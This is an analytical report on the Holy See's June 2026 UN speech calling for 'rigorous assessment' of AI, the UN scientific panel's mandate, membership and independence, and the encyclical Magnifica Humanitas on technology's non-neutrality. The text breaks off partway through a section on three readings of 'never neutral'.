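# The Holy See's call for a "rigorous assessment" of AI and the first report of the UN scientific panel

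## What the Holy See said at the UN on 19 June 2026

On 19 June 2026 Monsignor Marco Formica, a diplomat of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, spoke to the United Nations General Assembly in New York about artificial intelligence (AI). He spoke at a briefing by the two heads of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel), a new UN expert body that was due to publish its first report twelve days later. Formica asked governments to regard a "rigorous assessment" of AI's opportunities and risks "not as an obstacle to progress, but as an act of responsibility". Catholic news outlets based their headlines on that sentence. The published speech (Holy See Mission, 2026) has fewer than 400 words and three footnotes. Two cite a letter by Pope Leo XIV, and the third cites the resolution that set up the Panel.

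### The meeting and the speaker

The General Assembly created the Panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. According to UN India's *AI explained*, their role is scientific and not regulatory, so they assess the evidence and governments decide what to do with it. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and a Nobel laureate. They brief the General Assembly up to twice a year in an "interactive dialogue", where delegations comment and ask questions. The meeting of 19 June was the first. The Panel also supplies evidence to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN conference that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

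Formica could speak because the Holy See is an observer state at the UN, a status it has held since 1964. A 2004 General Assembly resolution, reproduced in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations* (2004), sets out the rights that come with that status. The Holy See may speak in debates, circulate documents under its own name and co-sponsor draft resolutions that mention it. It also has the right of reply, which lets a delegate respond to speeches made in a debate, as UN News explained at the time in *Resolution expands participation of Holy See in UN*. The Holy See can therefore try to persuade the General Assembly on AI, but it may not vote or put forward candidates.

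The Holy See is also distinct from Vatican City State, the small territory in Rome that the pope rules. The two send separate delegations. The delegation of Vatican City State (2026), for instance, spoke about AI at a UN forum on digital technology in Geneva in July 2026.

The mission's text of the speech does not name the speaker, but the June newsletter of the Holy See Mission (2026) gives Formica's name and his rank, counsellor. The post of permanent observer, ordinarily the mission's senior voice, was vacant in June, so Formica's rank is not a sign that the Holy See thought the meeting minor. *Lebanese Archbishop El-Kassis to Serve as Holy See's Permanent Observer to UN* (Missouri Catholic Conference, 2026) likens the post to an ambassador's. Pope Leo had moved Archbishop Gabriele Caccia from New York to Washington on 7 March (Holy See Press Office, *Resignations and Appointments*, 2026),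 and the Holy See Press Office (2026) announced his successor, Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, only on 25 July. In between, the mission's staff shared the speaking. Six days after the AI meeting, Formica addressed the Security Council as chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs a mission in the absence of its head. *Holy See tells UN* (Christian, 2025) reported that he had spoken under the same title a year before.

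### The argument of the speech

After thanking the co-chairs, Formica cited *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), which concerns the human person in the time of AI. It was presented on 25 May 2026, less than four weeks earlier, according to a message from Cardinal Parolin (2026), the Holy See's Secretary of State. Drawing on the encyclical, Formica said that new technologies are not yet fully predictable, which "complicates the assessment of their potential impact" on people's dignity and on the common good.

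This is a modest empirical claim that few people who work on AI would dispute. Formica then went straight from the difficulty of assessment to welcoming a body whose job is to assess. That step is a little odd, but it makes sense if one thinks that uncertainty is the reason to have a standing group of scientists. If anyone could predict a system's effects from its design, governments would hardly need the Panel. The same uncertainty also limits what the Panel can deliver. Earlier in the meeting, Bengio had warned the delegates that the report would not contain all the evidence they wanted because some of it did not exist yet.

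Formica welcomed the Panel's mission as a "sound scientific foundation" for the governance of AI, wording close to that of the Panel's mandate. In that sentence he mentioned only risks and impacts. He first mentioned opportunities after two sentences about the Panel's coming report, in a sentence about responsibility, where he gave them equal weight.

By "assessment", Formica could have meant at least two things. One is evaluation, a structured test of what a particular AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers and outside testers evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a government could in principle make a model's release depend on the result. Another is the kind of work the Panel does, in which its members gather, weigh and write up the existing evidence. Formica probably meant the second, since his sentence directly follows his remarks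 about the Panel's report.

How much Formica was claiming depends on which kind of assessment he meant. A survey of the evidence does not by itself delay any product, so it is easy to agree that it is no obstacle to progress. A compulsory test before release might well delay one, and Formica offered no argument about that case. Assessment can also be both a responsibility and an obstacle. An engineer who delays a bridge to check the steel is acting responsibly but is still delaying the bridge. Formica can fairly mean that any such delay is no reason to skip the check, which is a judgement about priorities that measuring the delay would not settle.

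Formica then gave his reason for urgency, a "widening gap" between the pace of technological change and the slower growth of national and international norms, institutions and safeguards. This is the most testable claim in the speech. Because "widening" asserts a trend, supporting it would require measuring how fast AI and the rules are each changing and comparing them over time. Formica gave neither figures nor a source. He probably felt no need to, because Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, had opened the meeting with much the same observation about technology and the ability to govern it.

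Formica then moved from the state of the world to philosophy, saying that "Technology is never neutral". He was rejecting value-neutrality, the thesis that a technology carries no values of its own and that only its uses are good or bad. He said that technology reflects the priorities and assumptions of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it, and that every system embodies choices in what it "measures, ignores, and optimises". For example, a program that ranks job applicants has to score them on something, and whoever picked the score has already taken a view of what makes a good applicant, before any employer puts the program to good or bad use.

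No experiment could establish that technology is *never* neutral, though examples like this one can make the claim more or less plausible. The claim also differs from saying that technology is bad, and in its May newsletter the Holy See Mission (2026) summarised the encyclical's position as "neither neutral nor inherently harmful". This position is closer than one might expect to that of the European Union, whose delegate told the same meeting that technology is not good or bad in itself and that the outcome depends on how it is used. The delegate also asked for safeguards in design.

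Formica concluded that because AI is not neutral, ethical considerations must shape the technical work "from the outset". He backed this with a second passage from the encyclical, in which the Pope argues that one must examine how a system's makers designed it and "what vision of the human person and society is embedded" in its data and models, as well as whether people use it for good or bad ends. The force of this moral demand depends on the philosophical claim that designers put values into their systems. If they did not, there would be much less reason to consider ethics at the design stage.

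It is less clear to whom the demand is addressed. Formica named no companies or regulators. The Panel could not take it up in full because, as Bengio explained that morning, its members report evidence and leave choices of value to governments. If every system embodies choices through what it measures and ignores, the same is presumably true of every assessment, though the speech does not address this. A panel of scientists has to decide which effects of AI to count and which to leave for later. That need not make the Panel's findings untrustworthy, but it puts the opening call for a scientific foundation somewhat in tension with the later claim about neutrality. A rigorous assessment in Formica's sense would therefore have to be open about how it chose what to include.

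The speech is nearly free of theology. Formica closed by committing the Holy See to international efforts to ensure that AI promotes human dignity, upholds the common good and preserves "the God-given vocation of the human person". Only the last aim presupposes belief in God. Dignity and the common good have religious roots in Catholic teaching, but in the same meeting several governments appealed to dignity, and France to the common good, without any religious premise. Formica's points about assessment, the gap and design do not depend on the phrase about vocation.

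He said he hoped the Panel's report would inform the discussion in Geneva, and he said that ethics must come in early. He did not call for a treaty, a ban on any kind of system, a pause in development or a new institution. He also asked the co-chairs no questions, although Baerbock had urged delegations to ask difficult ones and many did. A government could endorse the entire speech without changing any laws. That made the speech easy to agree with, so agreement in the room is weak evidence that anyone would act on it.

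### The replies and the press

Formica was the last delegate to speak, nearly two and a half hours into the meeting and after more than thirty others, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The 2004 resolution places the Holy See after the last member state on a list of speakers, and the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* on that resolution applies the same order to the General Assembly's annual general debate. This meeting had no list drawn up in advance, and delegates pressed a button when they wanted to speak, so Formica's place in the order fits the rule but may have been partly due to chance.

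The transcript is machine-generated and contains errors. For example, where the Pope "highlighted" a point in the mission's text, the transcript has "enlightened". Other differences seem to be real departures from the text. The mission's text addresses a "Madam President", but Formica apparently said "Mr. Chair", presumably because someone had taken over from Baerbock by then. The mission's text is the better guide to the wording of the speech, but the transcript is the best available source for the replies.

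Both co-chairs mentioned the Holy See when they answered. Bengio listed it with Russia, Indonesia, Algeria and France as having touched on the autonomy of AI systems, and went on to talk about AI agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act on its own in pursuit of a goal, using whatever tools it has. Formica had not mentioned agents or autonomy. His closest remark was the one about unpredictability. Bengio may have had that in mind, or he may have been loosely grouping comments from a long morning.

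Ressa replied more directly. She thanked the Holy See for the encyclical, which she said "we" had read and discussed, and added that they looked forward to more. She then moved on to how the Panel protects its independence, without addressing the claim about neutrality or any other argument in the speech. Her remark is good evidence that the Pope's letter had reached people on the Panel within weeks of its release. We can't tell from it whether the letter changed their report.

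The Catholic press was selective in a different way. On 22 June Catholic World News ran Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for 'rigorous assessment' of AI*, a short item that names Formica but quotes him only on responsibility and the widening gap, omitting the philosophical half of the speech. The same day, the newspaper of the archdiocese of Bogotá, El Catolicismo, reprinted a fuller report from Vatican News, the Holy See's own news service. That report, *IA*, names no speaker but includes the passage on neutrality and the quotation from the encyclical. Its headline mentions only evaluating AI's risks, though its first sentence also mentions the opportunities. Formica had called the growth of norms "slower", but the Spanish text describes technology as moving incomparably faster than the making of rules. It also ends its quotation from the closing commitment at human dignity, leaving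 out the one theological phrase.

The mission's own summary, in the June newsletter, differs in emphasis again. It opens with the need for rigorous, science-based evaluation, devotes the remaining two sentences to neutrality and ethics in design, and omits the line about obstacles and progress. This suggests that the diplomats who issued the speech thought its point about values was at least as important as the sentence that made the news.

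Formica wrongly said that the Panel would present its "first annual report" in Geneva, and both Catholic outlets repeated the error. About two hours earlier, Bengio had told the delegates that the July document was preliminary. He said the UN had appointed the Panel only in February, which left too little time for a comprehensive report, and that the first annual one would follow in 2027. Formica seems to have read out what the mission had prepared. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July, and on the report's web page the Panel promises an annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. A fair comparison of the July text with the rigour that Formica hoped for would allow for its preliminary status and for the roughly one month that, by Ressa's account, its forty authors had to argue it out.

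## The UN panel's mandate and independence, and what governments asked of it

The process that led to the Panel's tight first deadline had begun almost two years earlier, on 22 September 2024, when the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging agreement on international cooperation, and its annex on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact, governments committed to creating the Panel and the Global Dialogue. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, both ideas came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that had advised UN Secretary-General António Guterres since 2023.

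### Negotiating the terms

Costa Rica and Spain led the 2025 talks on how the Panel would work. Governments disagreed over how closely involved they should be with the scientists. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from Oxford, proposed a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, intended to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy.

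Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN and is now a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (10 June 2026), he recalls that his side wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative guidance. The richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". The outcome was closer to what the richer countries wanted, with all forty seats going to individuals and no council of governments above them.

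The ban on military topics also became stricter during the talks. The second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), described only the Compact, an earlier agreement, as concerning the non-military domain. The United Nations text of 24 June stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" military AI. By 17 July, the fourth revision had extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, which restricted what the scientists could study. The final wording is almost the same.

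The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up their priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both statements. The United States did not call for a vote on the AI text, although it did so that same morning on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

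### What the Panel may do

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Panel to produce scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its members therefore have no mandate to demand data from a company or inspect its models, and where research is missing, they can do little more than report the gap.

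The Panel must give the General Assembly one summary report a year, along with thematic briefs whenever its members think them necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may, for instance, report what studies have found about whether labels help people recognise AI-made images, but it may not tell governments to require such labels. The distinction is not always this clear. If the Panel reported that one kind of safeguard works and another fails, ministers would know which to choose even without a recommendation.

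The limit on military topics is also blurry. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves out military uses of AI, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical and biological misuse so far as it concerns the military. Crime and terrorism remain within the Panel's remit. Bengio gave the delegates the example of cyberattacks, where the knowledge that makes an AI system good at programming also makes it good at finding weaknesses in other people's software. A criminal and an army could use the same system for the same attack, but the Panel can study only the capability and its criminal use.

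The General Assembly can also influence the Panel through its review of the Compact, scheduled for 2027 during the Assembly's 82nd session. It may then decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference, in the same year as the first full annual report. No government can edit the Panel's findings, but governments together can change the Panel or let it lapse while its first members still have more than a year to serve. This could understandably make the members more cautious, though it is hard to tell from outside whether it does.

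### The forty members and the vote

An open call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* lists three reviewers: the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Guterres then put forward a list of 40. Under the resolution, he had to seek outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions and between men and women, and to give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments had nominated. The resolution barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The list had 19 women and 21 men, from 37 countries according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

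The General Assembly appointed all forty panel members on 12 February 2026, for terms that end on 11 February 2029. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, in which 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia supported the appointments, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

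The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that she called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to the Associated Press, she also said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", that the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the UN had chosen the Panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

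Much of this does not apply to the Panel itself, which has no power to regulate or dictate anything. Lovelace's worry makes more sense if it is about how governments might use the Panel's work. If the UN issues an agreed account of AI's dangers, other governments may cite it when they write rules for American companies, and the United States would have had little control over the evidence. That is a coherent reason for a country with a large lead in AI to vote no, though it would count against almost any international assessment. She also had a point about transparency. The UN published its selection criteria and the number of applicants, but did not explain on its web page how reviewers weighed the criteria or how much a government's nomination helped.

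Ukraine's reason was much narrower. Its delegate supported the creation of the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. He said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Neznamov is managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The delegate's wording wrongly suggested that Neznamov heads the bank, but the concern about a conflict of interest was reasonable. Because the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one name without withholding support from the other thirty-nine. The United Nations account gives no reasons for Paraguay or Tunisia.

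### How the members wrote the first report

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, following a rule that one must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. They then had to decide how to work, because the resolution gave little guidance on this.

They divided the subject among seven working groups, and each member ranked the groups by where he or she could contribute most. The groups covered:

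- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- the management, governance and reliability of AI

Bengio told the General Assembly that any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. The whole Panel met weekly. By its own count it held more than 60 virtual meetings before publication, and most members attended two or three a week.

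The panel met in person once, for three days in Madrid in April, after Spain offered to host. At the meeting, members settled the structure of the report and formed a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Bengio found the meeting so useful that he asked the delegates to pay for more.

In Madrid the members also discussed what to do if one of them disagreed so strongly with a conclusion that it might hold up the whole report. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and sign off or decline, and that the report would state any remaining disagreement at the end. No single member could veto the majority view. According to the UN Transcripts record, Bengio said that nobody had declined. Ressa added that during drafting any member could challenge wording, add evidence or say they could not support a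 formulation, and that such dissent "stays visible".

The Panel's members could evidently see one another's objections, but readers got no dissenting statement because no member declined to sign. In a disclaimer, the Panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and says that no member need endorse every point. Ressa said that forty people who must agree "build toward the center", and that the delegates should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, the agreed findings are conservative about risk. The same process could also have trimmed claims about benefits, and an outsider cannot check either possibility without a record of what the members cut.

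A week after the Panel's report was published, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden made a similar complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026). They argue that a body with a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus has smoothed the disagreement away. They want the Panel to publish what it counts as consensus and how it handles minority views. They slightly overstate the Panel's disclaimer, quoting it as "no member endorses every point", when the Panel wrote only that it did not expect each member to endorse every point. Their request still seems fair, since Bengio spoke of including points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed but did not tell the delegates how large that majority was.

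### The climate and biodiversity panels as models

Two older bodies do comparable work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research on the climate, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does the same for nature. In both, scientists write the reports, but governments help to choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. The main differences, as Oweke and Tucker and colleagues describe them, are these:

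| | IPCC | IPBES | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | Three years | One year |
| Role of governments in the text | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Review drafts and approve the summary | No approval step |
| Who makes the rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states | A plenary of all member states | The Panel itself |

A report on AI that took seven years would describe systems that hardly anyone still used, but a short cycle leaves less time for review. The IPCC spends much of its longer cycle reviewing drafts, which is how errors and overstatements come to light. In its account of how it made the *Preliminary Report*, the Panel mentions its own meetings but no outside review, and Bengio spoke of consulting outside experts as something it might set up later. Oweke adds that the thematic briefs will get less scientific scrutiny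 than the annual reports. Because the briefs are meant to keep up with events between reports, they are likely to cover the newest subjects, where the evidence is thinnest.

Government approval is harder to judge. It can weaken a text, and Tucker and colleagues call the line-by-line procedure the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". Oweke notes that approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. No government has approved any of the Panel's report, and the United States, which voted against the Panel's membership, can ignore it without contradicting itself.

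Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments can filter the Panel's findings in some comparable way, or whether the Panel sets its own agenda. The first doubt seems overdone, since the resolution provides for no approval by governments and the United Nations FAQ rules out review or approval by the UN. The second is better founded. According to Bengio, the members chose the seven themes themselves, but in the *Preliminary Report* they say they stand "ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments could shape the Panel's work through such tasks without editing its reports.

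Oweke is most troubled by the lack of rules of procedure. He writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for "a vague resolution out of political expediency". That left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to both write and administer the rules, whereas in the older bodies the member states make the rules and a smaller bureau applies them. In practice, more of the members seem to have shared this work than he expected. Bengio described the full membership agreeing on open access to drafts and on the final sign-off, and the UN's list of members shows no vice-chairs. But the forty members can change rules they agreed among themselves just as easily, and outsiders cannot hold the Panel to rules they have not seen.

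### Independence from companies and governments

Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay independent of the industry it studies. Companies fund much of the research on AI, which he says steers research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. He points out that four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

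The count is right. Going by the United Nations list, the four are:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya
- Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind
- Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta
- Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford

The count is also narrow, since it leaves out Neznamov at Sberbank and Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Members can also have ties to government. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy. He serves on the Panel "in a personal capacity", so he does not speak for Japan there, but he may still have a stake in Japanese policy.

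The four people from industry, out of forty on the Panel, could not block a finding, because nobody has a veto. They could have more influence in a working group, which has fewer than six members on average, especially on a technical point that only they understood well, but members of the other groups could read the same drafts and object. A panel with no one from industry would have a different weakness, because the companies that build the most capable systems hold much of the knowledge about them. It seems reasonable to want some people from these companies on the Panel and to want to know exactly what their interests are.

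The resolution provides some safeguards for the panel's independence. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest when they were nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Members also have the UN legal status of "experts on mission", under which each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

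On 19 June the EU asked how the Panel's independence works in practice, and how the Panel keeps companies and institutions with ties to its members out of its internal deliberations. Ressa replied that governments and companies are bound to watch the Panel closely, which she considered healthy and distinct from interference. She said the Panel guarded against interference through continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who could see documents or attend meetings. Members, she said, raised any concern about undue influence openly within the Panel.

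These are sensible precautions, and the confidentiality directly addresses what the EU had asked. But Ressa did not say who decides whether a disclosed conflict is serious, or when a member must sit out a discussion. Confidentiality also keeps out people who might check the Panel's work, along with lobbyists. Tucker and colleagues compare the Panel with other bodies, including the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and the IPCC, which keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. The Panel could follow either example, but as far as outsiders can tell, it has so far done neither.

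The Panel's funding and staffing also raise questions about its independence. The Panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. The resolution encourages voluntary contributions on condition that they are public, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions. They say this is not evidence of capture. Dignum disclosed that she sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel.

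Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donor money and may give self-serving advice. The secretariat does include people from other agencies, but that office coordinates it. Three United Nations University staff helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the Panel on the substance of the text, which the Panel says was to protect its scientific independence.

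### What the delegations asked for

Nearly every delegate on 19 June praised the Panel's independence, which cost them nothing. Their requests were more revealing.

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 (G77) and China, the bloc of developing countries for which Oweke had negotiated. It asked what "concrete recommendation" the Panel was considering to widen access to technology and infrastructure, how to finance that access, and how to deal with intellectual property barriers. It also asked whether the July report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". In February the Group of 77 (2026) had already described the Panel as a source of "impartial and evidence-based advice" and of assessments of AI governance. Both the questions and the earlier description went beyond the resolution the bloc had agreed to, which describes the Panel's assessments as covering only opportunities, risks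 and impacts, not advice or governance.

India, a member of the bloc, endorsed Uruguay's statement but then asked for nearly the opposite. Its delegate urged "strict adherence" to the mandate and warned the Panel not to become a forum for "political negotiation or policy prescription". India also wanted the Panel to give equal attention to AI's opportunities rather than focus only on risks.

Bengio answered after the first eleven speakers. He said the Panel does not produce recommendations. If it made value choices on governments' behalf, he said, it would be "very quickly politicized" and would find it harder to stick to the facts. He said he agreed with India.

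About an hour later, China's delegate still hoped that "the recommendations in the report" would be practical and actionable, and wanted the Panel to identify best practices and a "scientific pathway" for developing countries. The Philippines asked for recommendations on every issue the Panel covers, and Kenya looked forward to them too. Some of these delegates were presumably reading prepared texts. But the demand is understandable, because a government with few specialists may get little from a summary of the evidence without recommendations, while a rich country with its own AI institutes can work out what to do from the evidence alone. Switzerland, which does have specialists, said that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's job.

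The EU and the UK asked the co-chairs how the Panel would convey a need for action, if its findings clearly pointed to one, without exceeding its mandate. Bengio replied that the Panel can tell governments what is at stake. He said some risks are far more serious than others, and that this should guide decisions even when the evidence is incomplete. Ressa was less careful about the limits of the mandate. She told the delegates that policy is "your job", but moments later she said "we recommend", and she ended by asking them for the courage to act. Urging governments to act is different from telling them which law to pass, but a delegate could reasonably have heard some prescription in her remarks.

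The published report also comes close to recommending policy in places. The Panel calls a platform at the UN for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". The wording is mild, but it is a judgement about what governments might do, and it favours the Panel's own parent institution. One of the Panel's planned thematic briefs, on governance instruments and how well they work, may be a better way to meet the demand. For example, a finding that a rule achieved its aim in three countries and failed in two others would help a small ministry a good deal while leaving the choice to the ministry.

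Other requests concerned scope and method. Russia wanted the Panel to keep to "purely" non-military matters and stay politically neutral, and complained that a small group of states holds most of the infrastructure and expertise. It also asked how humans can keep oversight of AI systems that help to build their successors, which Bengio discussed at some length. China warned against an AI "Iron Curtain" and asked for more sharing of knowledge and open-source technology. The EU proposed nine subjects for briefs, including labour markets, cybersecurity and the malicious use of AI by non-state actors. The Panel already planned to cover two of the nine, children and the environment.

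South Korea asked for a clear account of the current state of AI, so that governance would be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", and for help identifying which existing rules are still sufficient. It also wanted the Panel to show where there is a case for *global* governance, which few others requested. It asked to see the report before the Geneva meeting and received it five days beforehand. France told the Panel to guard its independence from both power and money and not to be afraid of sounding the alarm, which is compatible with South Korea's position as long as the evidence justifies the alarm.

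The UK was the most persistent about method. In February its delegate urged the new members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public. In June the UK asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. The co-chairs described their process in some detail that morning but did not say whether they would publish the rules. The UK also asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report, a separate expert review of AI's capabilities and risks. Ressa replied that Bengio had chaired that report and that the Panel had relied on it. This reliance saves effort, but it also means that the two reports are not independent opinions where they agree.

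The transcript contains no intervention that morning by the United States, the government with the most direct authority over many of the leading AI companies. Paraguay, Tunisia and Ukraine did not speak in their own names either, so the co-chairs faced no open opponent. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel, but in their personal capacity.

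## The encyclical behind the statement and the claim that technology is never neutral

Bengio had told the delegates that the Panel would leave choices about values to governments. Those choices are the main subject of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Formica quoted paragraph 4 on why AI is hard to assess, and paragraph 104 on why judging it ethically requires looking at more than how people use it.

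### The encyclical

Pope Leo XIV signed the letter on 15 May 2026, and the Holy See published it ten days later. The Vatican bulletin announcing it, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), notes that 15 May was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers in the industrial age. The choice of date suggests that the Pope thinks AI may change society as much as the factory did.

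The letter has five chapters and 245 numbered points, according to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026). It warns of "new forms of dehumanisation" and describes remaining human as an urgent duty. In *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, David Scheffer, a former US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, puts the letter's length at 42,300 words. He reads the Pope as wanting to direct AI towards the common good, not dismantle it, and as asking everyone to slow down and think.

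The Pope wants public oversight of data and technology, so that profit is not the only guide, and equal access to the opportunities they bring. He proposes transparent supply chains, ethical due diligence and cooperation between digital platforms to counter new kinds of online exploitation. He also wants the strictest ethical limits on AI in war, a subject the Panel is not allowed to study.

Paragraph 4 concerns immediate impact as well as long-term effects on human dignity and the common good, so assessment is a much larger job than testing a product. A laboratory can check before release whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but not what ten years of talking to chatbots will do to children's friendships. Some of what the Pope wants to know will only become clear after years of use.

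Formica left out a sharper passage, which the Catholic Herald (2026) quotes just before the lines from paragraph 104. In it, the Pope writes that making AI more moral will not suffice if only a small group decides what counts as moral. He calls for political involvement that can slow things down "when everything is accelerating" and that protects communities' chance to take part and ask questions. This is quite different from Formica's assurance that assessment is no obstacle to progress, and a delegate who agreed with Formica might well have hesitated over a call to slow down.

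The two can be reconciled, because "progress" is a moral term in Catholic teaching. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, says that not every technological advance is genuine human progress. If only what serves people counts as progress, a check that delays a harmful product does not hold back progress. But this makes Formica's assurance true more or less by definition, which is unlikely to satisfy a government that measures progress by growth or new products.

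### What came from the 2025 note

*Antiqua et Nova* appeared on 28 January 2025, under Pope Francis. Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, though they hoped others would read it too. Much of what Formica said about neutrality was already in the document.

Paragraph 36 of the note describes technical activity as "not neutral in character" because it is a human endeavour with a cultural side. Paragraph 41, which the Pope cites in paragraph 104 of his encyclical, goes further and holds that technological products reflect the worldview of their "developers, owners, users, and regulators". Formica listed nearly the same four groups: those who design, finance, regulate and use technology. Paragraph 41 also calls for attention to the vision of the human person that designers build into a system, which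 became the Pope's main point in the passage that Formica read out.

In paragraph 40 of the note, the Vatican states that people can direct AI to good or bad ends, and that a moral judgement must take account of how they do so. The next paragraph adds that the means and the underlying vision must also be judged. A commentary on the note from Santa Clara University, a Jesuit institution in California, agrees that the vision matters most but repeats that AI is "also a tool" for good or ill. This seems to be a difference of emphasis, since the note makes the same point.

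The note is more demanding about assessment than Formica's speech in one respect. It quotes Pope Francis, who wanted dignity and fraternity to be criteria for evaluating new technologies "before they are employed". So the teaching behind the speech covers judging technologies in advance as well as surveying the evidence. It does not specify who should judge them, or whether a bad result should stop a release.

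The note is also clearer than the speech about responsibility. In paragraphs 44 to 46 the Vatican argues that only persons can be fully responsible for what they cause, so somebody has to answer for each stage of a decision made with AI. That person is hard to identify because it is hard to trace how neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most modern AI, reach a result. The Vatican would leave ultimate responsibility with the human decision-makers and have regulation hold every legal entity involved accountable. On this view, denying that technology is neutral does not shift any blame from people to machines.

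### Three readings of "never neutral"

Formica's sentence could mean several things, some much easier to defend than others. The mildest reading is that designers' choices shape a technology's effects. If the program that ranks job applicants had used a different score or different training data, it would have ranked different people at the top. Hardly anyone denies this, and one can accept it and still think that all the values belong to the people involved and none to the program.

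A stronger claim is that a system favours some uses or outcomes over others, whatever its user intends. People can easily sit on a city bench with high bars between the seats, but a homeless person can't lie down on it, even if the council has forgotten why it bought the bench. Claims of this kind can be tested, for instance by comparing a ranking program's results for different groups of people.

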